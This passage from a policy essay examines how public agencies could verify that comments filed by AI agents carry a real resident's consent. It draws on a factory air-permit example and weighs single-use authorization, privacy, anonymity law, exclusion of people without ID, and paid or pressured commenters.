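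Retries make the limit of one submission hard to enforce. If the agent's connection fails and it tries again, two copies may arrive at almost the same moment, and both could pass the check before the agency marks the record as used. The software therefore has to check and mark the record in a single operation. Designers of payment systems face the same problem. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to verify agents' authority, cites a single-use rule that researchers have added to Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents.

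Google's protocol also uses a hash to link the buyer's signed permission to the contents of the purchase. If Brandt approved the finished comment, the record could likewise include a hash of the text, and the check would fail if the agent changed even a comma. This would be strong evidence for degree 3 on the scale of delegation, where she approves one submission.

A standing instruction can't include a hash of the comment because the comment hasn't been written yet. Brandt can sign only limits. Software can reliably compare docket numbers, but it may misjudge whether a 900-word comment goes beyond a request for night monitoring. The agency can avoid part of this problem by taking her position from the signed field and treating the text only as an argument. The tally will then be right even if her agent demands that the factory close.

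Her January instruction has no docket number either, so the record would have to cover "air permits within five miles of my house", with a limit of one comment per permit, and the agency would have to decide whether the factory qualifies. South and colleagues warn that instructions can become outdated when circumstances change, which is a reason for the record to expire in months rather than years.

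They also hope that such records will reduce reliance on apparent authority, because an outsider could check what the principal had authorized instead of inferring it from something like an email address.

The weakest point is Brandt's private key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards institute, reports that people commonly share their own logins with agents, and that businesses then struggle to tell the agent from the person. If Brandt's agent can use her key, it can sign its own authorization and pass every check in step 5. Signing should therefore require something the agent can't supply, such as her fingerprint on a device it doesn't control.

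### What agencies could use now

Standards for verifying consent are still at an early stage, especially for private individuals. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked on NIST's behalf how systems should handle agents that act for somebody else and how to trace an agent's actions to a human's permission (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). They planned to start with agents inside businesses, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and might later cover agents that belong to members of the public.

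The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is planning a demonstration project (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST reports that FIDO, an industry group, is in the early phases of looking at credentials that would tie consumers to their agents. IETF's *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), a draft for discussion among internet engineers, sets out how to connect an agent with the person who authorized it, but does not define a protocol or data format that an air agency could install.

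An agency could get much of the benefit with a simpler system. Brandt would log in to its website, choose the permit, state her position and receive a single-use code, which her agent would include with the comment. The agency would know which permit she had chosen and what she wanted, and could send her a copy of the comment. Each agency would have to run its own page, and Brandt would have to visit it for every permit, so this wouldn't work for her standing instruction. But the agency could distinguish her agent from an impostor without waiting for a new standard.

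### People without documents or devices

Every added verification step keeps some genuine commenters from taking part. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Near the glass factory, the people affected might include a teenager with asthma, a man whose licence has expired, and a recent immigrant who doesn't want to show papers to any government office, any of whom could know something useful about the smoke.

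Requiring digital identity can also distort a count by excluding people who lack it. Suppose 1,000 residents want to comment on a permit, and 800 of them have an accepted digital identity. Of those 800, 400 want a stricter permit, as do 160 of the 200 without an accepted digital identity. The full group favors the stricter permit by 560 to 440, but an agency that requires digital identity will record a tie at 400 each, even though nobody has forged a comment.

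An agency can reduce this loss by accepting comments on paper and letting people confirm them by phone or at a library. For low-stakes decisions, a few simple questions may be enough. Planning Magazine quotes consultants who suggest asking for a ZIP code or something that shows a person's connection to the issue, such as whether they cycle when the subject is bike lanes. These questions deter few people, but they won't stop a forger with a mailing list, which normally includes ZIP codes.

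### Checking a name without publishing it

Verification can also deter people by creating a record of their political opinions. Kelly Hickler, one of the consultants, told Planning Magazine that fear of leaked data discourages some people from commenting. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider could learn which services a person's agent visits. They describe alternatives that reveal only what the recipient needs, such as the fact that Brandt lives in the county, but these take more work to set up.

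An agency doesn't have to publish every name it verifies. The UK petitions site doesn't, and European law requires organisers and national authorities to destroy signers' data after fixed periods. An American agency may have less freedom to withhold names because public-records laws can cover its files. It could have a separate body check identities and pass on only the result, although the legislature might still have to protect that body's records from disclosure.

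Publishing comments helps people discover forged ones, but sending Brandt a copy would work better because she would not have to search a docket. An agency that notified people reliably would therefore have less reason to publish everyone's name. But the copy would reach her only if the agency had her real address, so email confirmation alone would not be enough.

### Comments with no name

Some people will comment only if nobody, including the agency, can identify them. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some only as "concerned parents and tax payers", and the state's elections commission fined her $100 for distributing unsigned campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's ban violated the First Amendment. It called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition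 of advocacy and of dissent". Adler and colleagues quote this passage when they discuss how credentials might affect dissent.

The ruling doesn't give every anonymous speaker a right to have their views officially counted. McIntyre was addressing her neighbours, who could judge the leaflet for themselves, and the Court left room for narrower disclosure rules. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states may generally disclose the names on referendum petitions, partly because disclosure helps expose fraud. Signers could still seek an exemption if they showed a reasonable probability of threats or harassment. The Court had also held in 1984 that the Constitution does not oblige officials who are making policy to listen to the public.

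A law that banned anonymous comments would therefore be harder to defend than a rule that let agencies read them without counting them. The second rule would also lose less information. Brandt's brother-in-law might know that the factory burns dirtier fuel at night, but he would risk his job by signing a comment. The air agency could send an inspector at night without knowing his name.

Even a voluntary check can pressure anonymous speakers. Adler and colleagues expect that others may discount what people write if they choose not to verify themselves. A personhood credential could help those who want to be counted without giving a name, but only if they trust the issuer. Someone who fears the state may reasonably hesitate to collect a credential from a state office, however strong its cryptographic guarantees.

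### A check for each use

An agency needs strong evidence only of the facts it relies on. This allows it to keep most comments easy to submit.

| Use of the submission | Suitable check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | No identity check, but limits on bulk filing | A fabricated study, or thousands of copies of one point |
| Count | A personhood credential or unpublished electronic identity, with a position on this proposal; email confirmation if little depends on the total | Paid or pressured support |
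| Testimony | Reliable contact details, the witness's confirmation of each fact, and a follow-up call if the fact matters | A lie or an honest mistake |
| Signature | Whatever proof the law requires, usually of identity | A real signature on a text the signer hasn't read |

Even when an agency considers only the arguments in a named comment, it should send a copy to any address it has for the person named. This protects that person without delaying the comment. Stronger checks can wait until officials want to rely on the number of comments or on someone's firsthand account. If Brandt's description of the plume could decide the permit, the agency would learn more from a ten-minute call with Brandt than from a digital signature.

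Paying people would defeat all of these checks. A campaign could offer residents $20 each to authorize a comment, and every identity, signature and confirmation would be genuine. Adler and colleagues also warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify an account with their own credentials and then hand it to software. Expiry dates and repeated checks make such farms more expensive to run, but an agency can't tell from a credential whether its holder acted out of conviction or for money. It could at least ask commenters whether anyone paid them, and treat a false answer as a false statement.

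Pressure is harder to deal with, and a receipt can make it worse. The factory's manager might ask employees to authorize comments in favour of a lenient permit and to forward the agency's copies as proof. For much the same reason, election officials avoid giving voters proof of how they voted. An agency could let people withdraw privately from the tally after they receive the copy, so that the manager could not rely on it as proof. That would work only if the agency did not publish the names it counted.

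Finally, both NIST and South et al. warn that frequent permission requests lead users to approve them by reflex. That is another reason to ask Brandt only about her position and what she has seen.

To find out whether people understood what they had authorized, an agency would have to ask some of them. It could call a random sample of commenters and ask, "What did you ask us to do about the factory?" If 200 people answered and 90% gave the same position as their comment, the rate among everyone willing to answer would probably be between 86% and 94%. A wrong answer would not prove that a comment was forged, since people forget. But if half the answers contradicted the comments, the agency would have good reason not to rely on the total, even if every signature was valid.
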